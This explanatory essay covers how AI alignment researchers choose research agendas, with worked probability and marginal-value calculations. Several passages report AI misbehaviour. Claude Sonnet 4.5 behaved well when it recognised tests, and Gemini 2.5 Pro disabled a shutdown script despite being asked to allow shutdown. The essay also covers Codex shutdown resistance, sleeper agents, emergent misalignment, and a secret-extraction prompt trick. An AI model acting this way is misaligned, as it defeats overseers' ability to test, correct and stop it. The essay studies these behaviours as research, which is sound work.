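# How AI alignment researchers choose what to work on, and why they choose differently

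## What an alignment researcher is choosing between, and with what resources

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, including when the systems are more capable than people. It is a young field that borrows from machine learning, mathematics, philosophy and neuroscience. Its researchers disagree about how hard the problem is, which methods could solve it, and whether today's systems resemble dangerous future ones closely enough to learn from. The field has no agreed list of open problems, so someone entering it has to choose what to work on.

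Alignment researchers mostly choose between agendas. An agenda is a line of research that lasts years and has its own problem, methods and reason for mattering. A project is one piece of work inside an agenda, often a single experiment or paper. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) sorts a year of public work into about 70 agendas, but it defines them more loosely, grouping work that has similar methods, similar aims, or just the same circle of leaders and collaborators. Some agendas are tightly run, like the work on circuits (small mechanisms inside a neural network) at the AI company Anthropic. Others have no leader, like "iterative alignment", the correction of models by adjusting their outputs, which most of the industry does routinely. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry and concede that they mostly caught work already clear enough to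 publish, so the full list of agendas is longer and the missing ones are less clearly defined.

A bad project wastes much less time than a bad agenda. Ethan Perez, who runs a team at Anthropic, said in an interview, *How I select alignment research projects* (2024), that he often tries an idea and sees the result within a day, sometimes with no more than a few messages to a model. Someone who picks the wrong agenda may need years to find out.

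People also tend to confuse what the field should do with what a particular person should do. The field has to divide its researchers and money among many agendas, whereas a person usually works on one, which need not be the one the field most lacks. Suppose a neuroscientist decides that some branch of mathematical alignment theory should have twice its present staff. It doesn't follow that she should join it, since she may be bad at the mathematics and others may be about to join. She might just as sensibly spend her career on an agenda that she thinks should get five per cent of the field's money, if she is one of the few people able to do it.

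*The shortest path between Scylla and Charybdis*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, advises researchers to pick the direction that, on their own model of the risk, reaches a solution in the fewest steps. Some research is so concrete that its results won't carry over to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work, and some is so abstract that it won't connect with practice in time. The rule gives different people different answers because the same work can look too abstract on one person's model and too concrete on another's.

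Three terms describe what goes into such a model. A threat model is a specific account of how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. A theory of change is the chain of steps by which a piece of research is expected to improve the outcome. A person's timelines are their probability distribution over when AI of a given capability level will arrive.

### The main agendas

Developers train neural networks instead of writing them line by line, so nobody can tell from the code why a model does what it does. This makes good behaviour in tests weak evidence about situations nobody tested. Interpretability researchers study the model's internals, and the more ambitious among them break a model into interacting components, work out what each computes, and check their account by intervening on the components. Pragmatic researchers settle for simpler tools such as probes, which are small classifiers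 that take a network's internal activity as input. A probe might flag a lie without explaining how the model produced it.

Scalable oversight is about supervising work that the supervisor could not do and perhaps cannot follow. One proposal is debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge. It depends on true claims being easier, in the end, to argue for convincingly than false ones. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker model supervises a stronger one, and researchers measure where the supervision fails as the gap in capability grows.

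Testing a lie detector requires a model that lies, so some researchers build misaligned models on purpose. They call these "model organisms", after the flies and mice used in biology, and study how the bad behaviour arises, whether detectors catch it and what removes it. The nearest entry in the Arb Research list is emergent misalignment, the finding that further training on one narrow antisocial task can make a model deceptive or resistant to shutdown in unrelated settings.

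The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, does theoretical work on failures too rare for testing to find. If a model does something catastrophic on one input in a billion, a million random tests have about a one in a thousand chance of finding it. ARC's researchers want to define formally what counts as an explanation of a network's behaviour, and to find such explanations automatically, so that they can calculate how likely an extreme output is. They are currently trying to develop a method whose predictions are certifiably at least as accurate as estimates from sampling.

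Agent foundations is even more abstract. Its researchers are trying to work out mathematically what an agent is and what it would take for one to keep its goals while rewriting itself, since there is no settled account of either. Before designing systems, they hope to prove which kinds of aligned system are impossible and what conditions any possible one must meet.

A goal like "keep people healthy" depends on concepts of a person and of health, and an AI might have different concepts. Researchers on natural abstractions, such as John Wentworth, want a theory of how minds form concepts and when one mind's concepts translate into another's. With such a theory, they would try to find the part of an AI that holds its goal and replace that goal with the user's values, expressed in concepts the AI already has.

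Developers also lack a theory of which training procedures produce an aligned agent. Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda is an attempt to develop one. The plan is to develop a mathematical theory of agents that covers both humans and AIs, use it to define what it means for two agents to be aligned, and derive formal requirements on training from that definition. Much of the work so far concerns infra-Bayesianism, a reworking of probability theory for agents that cannot hold a complete model of a world bigger than they are.

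Steven Byrnes, whose agenda is called brain-like AGI safety, expects AGI to learn roughly as brains do, through some form of reinforcement learning (learning from reward) that hasn't been invented yet. Researchers don't yet know which rewards would make such a system care about people. Human social and moral instincts seem to depend partly on hardwired circuits, so Byrnes is trying to work out what those circuits do and which aspects of them an engineer could adapt.

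There are many other agendas. In AI control, for instance, researchers assume that a model is actively hostile and design ways to get useful work out of it anyway. Arb roughly estimates that the agendas range in size from about three people to more than 500.

These agendas are meant for different levels of difficulty, so they aren't rival answers to one question. Arb Research tags many of its entries with a target case, a guess at how hard alignment would have to be for the work to matter most. It marks debate, ARC's theory and Byrnes's agenda as aimed at the worst case, in which AI systems commonly seek power and deceive without any practice. It gives emergent misalignment the milder label "pessimistic". Two researchers can therefore agree about the quality of a piece of work but disagree about whether its target case is likely.

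### What a researcher spends

The obvious drawback of a doctorate is that it takes years. Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, that skipping a five-year doctorate was the most important thing he did. He was joking a little, and he attributed most of his success to luck. He had also entered interpretability when the field was tiny. His case shows that a doctorate is optional in at least one research agenda, but it is a poor guide to what happens to the average person who skips one.

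Researchers run out of attention before they run out of years. The Arb Research review has about 800 links for its year, up from some 300 in the previous edition, which the reviewers attribute both to growth in the field and to a more thorough search. Nobody reads all of that closely while also running experiments. Africa (2026) argues in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* that AI is rapidly taking over the technical execution, while the judgement to turn a vague worry into a precise question remains scarce. If so, researchers have more reason to ration their hours of careful thought than their hours of coding.

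How much compute a researcher needs depends heavily on the agenda. Agent foundations needs almost none, and some interpretability work needs little. Nanda's *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* (2025) sets beginners exercises on GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model that fits on a laptop, and recommends freely downloadable models for later work. To experiment on the internals of the newest commercial models, however, a researcher generally has to work at the company that owns them or have its cooperation.

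Reputation brings collaborators, job offers and grants. A researcher earns most of it within one agenda, and earns it fastest in a small one. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that a newcomer to a fast-growing field can very quickly become one of its most experienced people, for reasons that have little to do with ability. He had joined DeepMind to do his own research, but a few months later the team's lead stepped down and he ended up taking over.

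Mentors' time is another scarce resource. Nanda calls a good mentor "a major accelerator" and tells newcomers to make finding one a priority, particularly for learning research taste, the ability to judge which questions and approaches will prove fruitful before the results are in. He has supervised about 50 people in four years and still gets more email than he can answer, so he sends people who ask him for mentorship to MATS, a training programme that pairs newcomers with established researchers. He also suggests writing to junior researchers, who have more time and can often teach a beginner just as well. That works in interpretability, which has many junior researchers, but on an agenda with only three people, a newcomer depends on whether one particular person has time.

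### Who is free to choose

A doctoral student has several years and, with luck, a supervisor who acts as a mentor. The supervisor is also the main constraint on the choice of topic, since few supervisors can guide a thesis far outside their own expertise, and the student's funding often comes from a grant for a specific project. The student needs results that examiners will accept, so changing agenda in the third year is risky.

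An employee of an AI company gets compute, models and experienced colleagues, but usually joins a team whose research area is already set. Arb Research's review lists separate teams at Anthropic for interpretability, control, character and the stress-testing of its alignment methods, among others, and teams at Google DeepMind for oversight and interpretability. Employees therefore make most of the choice when they accept the offer. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, however, said in a remark quoted in the review that he very rarely gets to have anybody work on anything, because researchers work on what they want. That may well be true of the people a chief executive tries to persuade in person, but it is weak evidence about a new hire on a safety team. Some options are also hardly available at companies, since none of the company teams in the review is named for agent foundations,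 natural abstractions or the learning-theoretic agenda.

The independent grantee is in principle the freest of the three, because nobody assigns the work. But the grantee has to persuade a funder before starting and again when the money runs out, has to pay for any compute, and has no senior colleague nearby. Philanthropic and public money still sustains some very individual agendas. The Astera Institute supports Byrnes, and Kosoy's agenda has several funders, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the British research agency ARIA.

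### Why most people settle on one agenda

Learning an agenda takes a researcher the same amount of time however long she then works on it. Suppose she has six years, and each agenda takes 18 months to learn before she produces anything its other researchers can use. If she takes up one agenda, she has 4.5 productive years. If she takes up two, she has three productive years in total, or a year and a half on each. Learning four would take all six years.

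In general, a researcher who has *T* years and needs *L* years to learn each agenda has *T* − *kL* productive years if she takes up *k* agendas. Adding a second agenda reduces her productive time by a fraction *L*/(*T* − *L*), here one third. Shorter AI timelines reduce *T*. If she thinks her work can only matter for the next three years, one agenda leaves her 18 productive months and two leave her none.

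The 18 months is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. Nanda allows at most a month for the basics of interpretability, then two to four weeks of throwaway projects lasting one to five days each, then research sprints of a week or two that grow into full projects. On that schedule a newcomer is doing some kind of research after about two months. With two months in the formula, the second agenda takes only 3 per cent of her productive time, too little to base an argument on. But Nanda also thinks his field is unusually easy to learn alone, and he tells beginners to ignore research taste at first because it comes slowly. Learning to choose experiments takes up much more of the time than learning to run them. For an agenda built on new mathematics, even the basics presumably take longer.

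The formula also counts every productive year equally, but the fifth year on an agenda is probably worth more than the second, because taste, reputation and contacts build up, at least until the good problems run out. This is another reason to stay on the same agenda.

Splitting effort between agendas can still be worthwhile, most clearly when they share skills. If two thirds of what the researcher learned for one agenda carries over to the other, she needs six months to learn the second instead of 18, and she keeps four productive years instead of three. Many people who seem to work on several agendas manage it this way. Arb Research lists Nanda under five entries, for example, and all five are kinds of interpretability. Very little of what someone learns in interpretability would carry over to infra-Bayesianism.

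Hedging is a weaker reason to take on a second agenda than it sounds. If each agenda has an even chance of proving worthless, independently of the other, adding a second cuts a researcher's chance of wasting her career from 50 to 25 per cent, but it also cuts her expected useful years from 2.25 to 1.5. If she cares about the outcome and not her own record, the expected years should matter more, because other people are already working on the agendas she passes up. A second agenda is worthwhile as a hedge mainly when she can discover early that one of the two is worthless and spend her remaining years on the other.

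Collaboration lets researchers work on a problem without first learning a new field, because a collaborator already knows it. An engineer can spend two weeks building a prototype for a theorist without either having to master the other's field. The company AE Studio looks for overlooked ideas, teams up with theorists who could use engineers, and builds the first version.

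## How researchers connect their work to the outcome they want

A prototype makes people safer only if several other conditions hold. Suppose a researcher is building a probe to detect when an AI is lying, and hopes it will help prevent a catastrophe. For the probe to do that, advanced AI has to be dangerous in the way she fears, by deceiving the people who run it. The probe has to work, both on the systems she can experiment on now and on the dangerous ones, which may differ a good deal. The developers of the dangerous systems have to install it, and somebody who sees the alarm has to be willing and able to stop the model.

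This chain is her theory of change. She can estimate how likely the whole chain is to hold by giving each link a probability and multiplying the probabilities. The numbers here are invented.

| Link | Probability, if the earlier links hold | Product so far | Final product if this link alone gains 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The threat model is right | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.012 |
| The research succeeds | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.015 |
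| The result applies to the systems that matter | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.012 |
| Developers adopt it | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.0125 |
| Adoption changes the outcome | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.012 |

None of the links is hopeless, but the chance that they all hold is only 1 per cent. Adding *d* to a link's probability *p* multiplies the overall chance by 1 + *d*/*p*, so the same increase helps most at the weakest link, which here is the research itself.

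Some links are easier to improve than others, though. With another month on the method, the researcher might raise her chance of success from 0.20 to 0.22, and the product to 0.011. If she spent the month making the detector cheap to run on a developer's own servers, and adoption rose from 0.4 to 0.6, the product would be 0.015. She gains the most by working on the link that a month of work would raise by the largest proportion. She can't improve the first link, because her work doesn't change whether deception is the danger. She can only learn more about it, and choose another agenda if she turns out to be wrong.

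There are two common mistakes in this calculation. The first is to treat the links as independent. Suppose she has a 0.3 chance of building the detector if deception is a minor problem, but only a 0.1 chance if models become skilled deceivers, because they would be harder to catch. If she thinks the two cases are equally likely, her overall chance is 0.2, the figure in the table. But her work matters only in the second case, so she should have used 0.1, which lowers the product to 0.005. Dependence can also raise the product. Developers who have just caught a model deceiving them would presumably be more likely to adopt a lie detector, and if that doubles the chance of adoption to 0.8, the product returns to 0.01.

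The other error is to leave out alternative routes. The detector might also convince a regulator, or help a colleague find out how deception arises in training. If there are three more routes, each with the same 1 per cent chance, the chance that at least one of the four works is about 3.4 per cent. Adding the four chances gives 4 per cent, which is slightly too high because every route needs the threat model to be right and the research to succeed, which has a joint probability of 0.1. Given both, each route works with probability 0.1, so if the routes are otherwise independent, at least one works with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34. More routes can't raise the total above 10 per cent unless she also improves the two links they share.

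### Working backward from the final problem

A researcher who works backward asks what would have to exist just before the good outcome, then what would have to exist before that, until she reaches something she could begin now. John Wentworth described his own research this way in *The Plan* (2021). He wanted an AI that correctly learns human values and acts on them. In his view, researchers first had to clear up some basic confusions about what an agent is, so he started there. He didn't specify the steps after value learning. He gave the plan a better than even chance of working in time, though his median guess was that AGI was only 10 to 15 years away.

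Thane Ruthenis's essay on Scylla and Charybdis describes a fuller procedure. A researcher first forms her own view of the threat, of how machine-learning models work and of what is known about agents. She then asks how each agenda is supposed to help, what picture of the risk it assumes, and whether she believes that picture. This rules out some agendas but usually leaves several. Ruthenis thinks it is risky, though tempting, to choose between them by personal fit. If she picks an irrelevant agenda because it suits her, her work will have no impact, whereas she would contribute something to a relevant one even at a disadvantage, and might find retraining surprisingly easy.

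Ruthenis instead wants researchers to look at how far each agenda is from two opposite failures, being too concrete and being too abstract. A researcher who catalogues the neurons of one language model at first learns things that are true of all language models. After a while she is learning only about that one, which doesn't help with AGI. More controversially, Ruthenis thinks the same could be true of studying language models at all, if AGI turns out to be something else. A theorist, on the other hand, might start with a general theory of algorithms, planning to narrow it down to agents, then to AGI, then to aligned AGI. This would work given unlimited time, but in practice the theory would be finished long after the systems it was meant for were built. Concrete work tends to fail at the third link of the chain, where the result has to apply to the systems that matter, and abstract work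 at the second, because nobody finishes it in time.

On this view, the best choice is the smallest project that would still be enough to align AGI. Ruthenis's candidate is a theory of the world-models inside AI systems, which might let engineers find the part of a system that searches for plans and give it a goal they choose. He concedes that this project looks out of touch to anyone who thinks today's language models only need to be scaled up, and unserious to anyone who thinks alignment will need much more manual control over the design.

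However, the rule assumes that a researcher is looking for one project that is "sufficient" alone. A researcher who expects safety to come from several imperfect measures used together has to choose among partial projects, and the rule gives her little help with that.

### Working forward from results

Working forward means starting with something that seems to work and deciding later, or along the way, what it is good for. Ethan Perez, in *How I select alignment research projects*, calls this bottom-up choice. He contrasts it with top-down choice, which starts with a problem he wants to solve, and he often uses both in one project. He had a top-down reason for choosing adversarial robustness (making models resist inputs designed to defeat their safeguards), because he expected jailbroken models to be capable of serious harm fairly soon. But he had no argument from first principles about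 whether to retrain the model, monitor it in use or work with its internals, so his team tried things and followed the results.

His bottom-up projects typically begin with a day of experiments. He writes up what he found and why it might matter, sends this to people inside and outside Anthropic, and uses their comments to decide whether to continue. He also writes two-page proposals that describe a problem, a possible solution and the experiments he would run. At that stage, the most relevant criticism is often that the project wouldn't be very important even if it were extremely successful. He finds the staff of Redwood Research, a nonprofit known for its work on AI control, particularly good at making this criticism. In effect, he uses quick experiments to test whether the research can succeed and relies on other people to challenge his reasons for thinking it would matter.

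All this depends on fast experiments. Perez sees two red flags: a round of experiments that takes more than a day, since he can't run it overnight and look at the results in the morning, and a month of setup before the first result. He allows exceptions for very good ideas, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. He guesses that it took many person-months to get going.

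One of his own projects shows what working forward can lead to. He wanted to test whether models would say that they seek power, and was paying a data company to write the test questions, which took about a week per round. One Friday he told his collaborators that he would get language models to write the tests instead, and by the end of the weekend he had hundreds. He changed his method because the old one was annoyingly slow, not because of any new argument about AI risk.

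Perez warns that choosing projects purely bottom-up works badly for junior researchers unless a mentor gives them a good direction or can tell them whether their own is well motivated. He doesn't claim strong intuitions about alignment himself, and says colleagues who are drawn to interesting problems have helped him a lot. He also thinks the approach is weak where experiments can't answer the question. Before the work on "sleeper agents", models with hidden bad behaviour that safety training failed to remove, his collaborator Evan Hubinger spent a week thinking about what kind of misaligned model they should demonstrate. Even so, Perez considers the bottom-up approach underrated. He has watched many junior researchers spend a month reading about alignment, find a good criticism of every idea, and become too discouraged to try any.

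A commenter on the interview thought this approach would lead to mediocre projects, because papers on whatever is quick and widely discussed will get attention, but someone else would have done something similar anyway. Perez answered that people who don't like his research shouldn't take his advice. He thinks some existing agendas are promising but short of people, so one quick and competent researcher could perhaps double the good work on one of them. He agreed that the approach is wrong for anyone who thinks the existing agendas are poor. He suspects the disagreement is really about whether alignment is short of ideas or short of execution. His own record isn't enough to settle that question, especially since he mostly describes projects that worked.

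### What interpretability is for

In *A longlist of theories of impact for interpretability*, Nanda (2022) collected 19 arguments he had heard for how understanding the mechanisms inside models would reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or something about as bad. They included better predictions about future systems and audits that check a model for deception. Nanda, then at Anthropic, said that the views were his own, that the arguments overlapped a lot and that he hadn't thought hard about the categories. He later said that the list had taken him one to three hours and that some of the theories mattered much more than others. He still preferred having several theories in mind to reasoning carefully back from a single fragile one.

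In an exchange under the list, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind was more excited about using interpretability to improve training than about using audits to help developers coordinate, because more things have to go right for coordination to work. An audit might reveal a dangerous model, but rival developers would then have to agree to hold back. If there is an even chance that they will, this extra step halves the expected value of using audits this way. Shah didn't think anyone had to choose between the two.

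Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023) attacked the list at length in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, though he admitted to erring towards overly strong claims in order to start a discussion. He argued that interpretability had mostly explained behaviour after the fact, had shown little use for prediction, and might do harm by helping developers build more capable systems. He also argued that researchers would do better to pursue the goals on the list directly. Those who want to catch deception, for example, should look for the best way to do so, which may not involve understanding the model. Having 19 routes is also less reassuring if most of them need the same breakthrough.

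Many researchers seem to have been keen on studying model internals before they had a clear idea of its purpose. Many attendees at a workshop in summer 2023 were excited about the topic, and a session leader there wrote *Impact stories for model internals* (2023) to help them think through what they were aiming for and why.

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, replied under Segerie's post that this was the wrong way to reason about novel science, because big breakthroughs open up possibilities that are very hard to imagine beforehand. The later essay *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* calls the critique largely well argued and grants it three valid points, but disagrees with its conclusion. Segerie became more hopeful about interpretability, mainly because of sparse autoencoders. These are small networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of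 a few features from a large dictionary, and researchers hoped that each feature would stand for one recognisable concept.

### Why Nanda's team changed course

Sparse autoencoders had the opposite effect on Nanda's team. In a July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, Nanda said he no longer hoped to reverse-engineer models completely, but thought that identifying 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time would be useful alongside other safety techniques. That December, the team explained in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped aiming for complete reverse-engineering and now picked problems that seemed directly on the path to AGI going well.

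The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It measured progress by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activity while using few features. The score improved, but nobody knew how useful it was to reduce the error without eliminating it. The team learned more by testing the autoencoders on specific tasks. It had predicted that probes built on their features would perform better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The autoencoders also did poorly at removing knowledge from a model. They were good at finding things nobody was looking for, such as a model's internal signal for whether it has learned any facts about a person or place. The team concluded that they were useful, but not enough to justify the effort the field was putting into them.

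Nanda began his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, given the day after the announcement, with the case studies that had influenced him. The announcement leads with one from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to zero, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. Jack Lindsey's team of five found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to awareness of being tested, and when they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. Google DeepMind points out that the direction might contain some concept related to misalignment, in which case subtracting it caused the bad behaviour. Nanda's team doubts this but thinks it needed checking.

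Nanda's team investigated another case without needing access to the model's internals. While solving maths problems in a test environment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down, even after being asked to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's written reasoning and found what looked like confusion over two conflicting instructions. When they said in the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied. Palisade, another research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resist shutdown even with that instruction, so the explanation may not cover every model.

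Projects on the team now usually have a North Star, which is the team's term for a stepping stone toward a good outcome, and a proxy task that researchers can attempt on today's models. Suppose the aim is to catch AI systems that scheme against their developers. One North Star is being able to find hidden goals in powerful systems. As a proxy task, researchers can train a model to have a secret goal and see whether colleagues who don't know the goal can discover it. A proxy task is good if success would convince the researcher that she had moved closer to the North Star. A bad one can mislead her, as when a lie detector gets a high score by catching only models that openly write that they are about to lie.

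The team starts with the simplest methods, including ones that ignore the model's internals, and tries harder ones only when those fail. Segerie had said much the same two years earlier when he told researchers to pursue each goal directly.

A project can still start from curiosity, as long as it ends with a test. Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin, whom the team supervised, compared a model trained to reason at length with its own earlier version. The two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model backtracks to recheck its work. The researchers guessed that the earlier version could already backtrack but was bad at recognizing when to do it. To test this, they built a hybrid in which the earlier model wrote the text and the reasoning model occasionally triggered backtracking. The hybrid recovered a substantial part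 of the reasoning model's performance.

Arb Research describes the theory of change behind pragmatic interpretability as applying interpretability skills to concrete problems to develop monitoring and control tools quickly. This chain is shorter than most on the 2022 list, but it still has Ruthenis's weak point, that results on current models may not carry over. A commenter on the announcement gave the example of getting a model to reveal a secret by forcing its answer to begin with words like "My secret is". This often works, partly because current models don't check for it, and a more capable model might well do so. Nanda's team expects that if AGI comes soon, the first truly dangerous systems will be fairly similar to today's language models. Researchers who doubt that have much less reason to choose pragmatic interpretability.

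The evidence for the change is uneven. The failed predictions about sparse autoencoders are the most persuasive, because the team had put much of a year's work into the hope that they would come true. The team selected the other examples, and the Sonnet one is awkward for its argument because Lindsey's project began with someone wondering what would happen if they steered the model toward thinking it was in real use. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help during the research, and is wary of focusing on them. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum goes further in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, arguing that researchers should commit either to understanding the model or to improving the metric, and that the pragmatic approach is an unstable mixture of the two.

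### Whether good work needs a theory of change at all

Wentworth thinks researchers should work directly on the final problem. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he complained that most of them avoid its hardest parts and work where progress is easy, an example of the streetlight effect. A LessWrong user who later reviewed the essay found much of it insightful but disagreed that researchers need to aim directly at solving the problem. The reviewer wrote that people can do great alignment work by following their curiosity and research taste, if those are well enough developed. The reviewer would rather see alignment as a field that develops a deep scientific understanding than as one organised around solving a single big problem.

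Ngo made a similar objection in a comment on Google DeepMind's announcement. He suggested that it is nearly impossible to identify a theory of change in advance for the most important breakthroughs. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had the theories, and they would have done even worse if they had only considered plans that produced results within ten years.

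Nanda's team accepts that this might be true. Its members disagree about how much undirected work there should be, but they want some of the field to do it. Their reply is about what one more researcher should work on, rather than what the whole field should do. They expect that there is already too much curiosity-driven science, because it is what many researchers enjoy most, though they admit they find it hard to tell how crowded ambitious reverse-engineering is.

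Shah replied to Ngo that the great majority of progress comes from incremental work, and that methods such as AI control or monitoring a model's written reasoning could prevent a catastrophe. Ngo conceded that this kind of engineering might reduce the risk, but said it would involve getting lucky. He wanted more work that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence. Another commenter said that open-ended curiosity had been a main driver of AI progress and so had helped create the danger.

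The historical examples are weaker evidence than they seem. People remember Newton and Darwin because their curiosity led to discoveries, and the examples don't show how many equally curious people found nothing. Newton and Darwin also had no deadline. Ngo's argument is strongest against requiring a detailed chain of steps from every project to the desired outcome, but it gives a researcher no way to tell in advance whether her own curiosity will be productive.

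In the discussion of his essay, Wentworth partly accepted that progress on a hard problem needn't look like a direct attack on it. He asked whether the work would still be relevant once the rest of the problem had been solved and several things had changed in ways nobody can yet predict, a test that doesn't require a full chain from the work to the outcome. He thought most work on correcting current models failed this test. He was more favorable to interpretability, which he said would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seems to have.

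The two sides disagree less than they seem to about who can safely follow their curiosity. The reviewer of Wentworth's essay says researchers need well-developed taste to do this. Google DeepMind attributes the success of Lindsey's looser style to great taste and to being among the first to look inside new frontier models. It expects that most of its readers have neither advantage. It advises people who repeatedly explore without finding anything they can validate to take on more focused projects for a while, partly because the skills they build will make their later explorations more productive.

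## What one more researcher adds, and who should do which work

A researcher may choose an agenda out of taste and curiosity, but how much she adds to it also depends on who is already working on it. She therefore needs to know the agenda's marginal value, which is the expected improvement from adding one more researcher to its current ones. People who give this kind of career advice usually estimate marginal value from three factors. Importance is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem, tractability is how much progress a given amount of extra effort produces, and neglectedness is how little effort the problem already receives.

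80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* turns each factor into a quantity, though it calls the first two "scale" and "solvability". A critic of the framework sets out the definitions in *Against neglectedness*. Slightly simplified, they are:

- importance = good done ÷ share of the problem solved
- tractability = share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in effort
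- neglectedness = percentage increase in effort ÷ extra person

When she multiplies the three factors, the middle terms cancel by definition and leave the good done per extra person. Neglectedness enters the calculation only because one extra person increases a group of 20 by 5 per cent and a group of 200 by 0.5 per cent.

To get a number, she also has to assume how the chance of success depends on the number of researchers. The usual assumption is that it grows with the logarithm of that number. If *n* researchers have a chance of *c* + *k* ln *n*, where *c* and *k* are constants and ln is the natural logarithm, one more researcher adds about *k*/*n*, the slope of the curve. Here *k* is the tractability and 1/*n* the neglectedness. Every doubling of the number of researchers adds the same amount, about 0.69*k*, whether from 10 to 20 or from 100 to 200. According to *Changes to how 80,000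 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, a doubling of resources might solve 1 per cent of a problem where progress is slow and 10 per cent or more of one where it is easy. Those figures correspond to a *k* of about 0.014 and 0.14.

Her personal estimate needs two more terms:

*w* × *k*/*n* × *f*

The first, *w*, is the chance that the agenda matters, meaning that every link in its theory of change holds, leaving aside whether the research succeeds. The last, *f*, is her personal fit, or how productive she would be on the agenda compared with a typical researcher on it. The value of avoiding a catastrophe is the same for every agenda, so she can leave it out. Here are two invented agendas.

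| | Agenda A | Agenda B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it matters (*w*) | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Tractability (*k*) | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Researchers already there (*n*) | 200 | 20 |
| Value of one typical researcher | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| Value if she is three times as productive on A | 0.0003 | 0.0002 |

B is less likely to matter than A and harder to make progress on, but a typical newcomer does twice as much good on B because it has a tenth as many researchers. A newcomer who is three times as productive as a typical researcher on A, but only typical on B, does more good on A. She would do equal good on either if she were twice as productive as a typical researcher on A. If another 20 people join B, bringing it to 40 researchers, a typical newcomer would also do equal good on either.

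Ruthenis warned researchers against choosing an agenda because it suits them. In this formula, a threefold advantage in fit makes up for an agenda being a third as likely to matter. That advantage can't make up for a *w* close to zero, which is the case Ruthenis had in mind. People disagree a great deal about *w*, so two researchers can use the same formula and get opposite answers.

Fit can be a large number. 80,000 Hours says that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times as much impact as the median. If so, a few very productive people pull the average well above the median. A researcher estimating her fit has to compare herself with the average, because *k*/*n* describes the average researcher. If nine people in a group produce one result each and the tenth person produces 50, the average is 5.9, and someone who matches the median has a fit of about 0.17. A newcomer who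 has no idea where she will end up can reasonably use the average, but a publication record or several rejections would give her some evidence of her own fit.

### Why a logarithm

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who worked on how to set priorities, derived the logarithm in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* by assuming that we know little about how hard a problem is. He imagines a problem that is solved as soon as total effort reaches some threshold. Nobody knows the threshold even to the nearest factor of ten. As a rough test of this, he suggests that no tenfold range should have more than a 30 per cent chance of containing the threshold. He then approximates this ignorance by treating every tenfold range between the lowest and highest plausible values as equally likely to contain it.

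Suppose an agenda would take between 10 and 100,000 researcher-years. That range spans four tenfold increases in effort, so each adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success, and *k* is 1 divided by ln 10,000, or about 0.11. If the agenda has only a 40 per cent chance of being workable at all, *k* falls to about 0.04, the figure for Agenda A.

She can use the same model to assess an agenda that has failed so far. After 1,000 researcher-years without success, she can rule out the lower half of the range. If she were certain that the agenda could work, this would double the chance that the next year of work succeeds. But failure is also evidence that the agenda can't work, and lowers her estimate of the chance that it can from 40 to 25 per cent. Together, these effects raise the value of the next year by only a quarter compared with her estimate before anyone had started. A long record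 of failure is therefore a weaker argument against an agenda than people tend to assume, provided that she knew nothing about its difficulty beforehand and has learned nothing from the work except that it hasn't succeeded yet.

Cotton-Barratt also argued that whole research fields, which contain many separate problems, should show roughly logarithmic returns. He cited Nicholas Rescher's *Scientific Progress* (1978), which found that first-rate discoveries arrived at a steady rate while the resources going into science grew exponentially. New drug approvals in the United States show the same pattern, though he noted that this may have other causes.

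Cotton-Barratt reports Roland Wagner-Döbler's finding that the number of first-rate contributors grows with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with the square root in new ones. Cotton-Barratt doubts that counting contributors measures progress well, but the difference could matter because alignment is a new field. If returns follow a square root, one more researcher adds about 3.2 times less to an agenda with ten times the staff, instead of ten times less. If the other factors for A and B keep the same proportions, A is then ahead by about 1.6 to 1, and the typical researcher should join A.

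There are also objections in principle to the logarithm. People usually justify diminishing returns by saying that researchers pick the low-hanging fruit first, but *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* points out that this model largely assumes its conclusion. Some work has no low-hanging fruit, and *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the example of a huge pile of trash in a backyard, where the cost of hauling it away is roughly proportional to the amount removed. Neglectedness is irrelevant for such a job. Some alignment work is presumably similar, such as running a well-understood set of tests on each new model, and the tenth person to help may be as useful as the second.

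### Counting the people on an agenda

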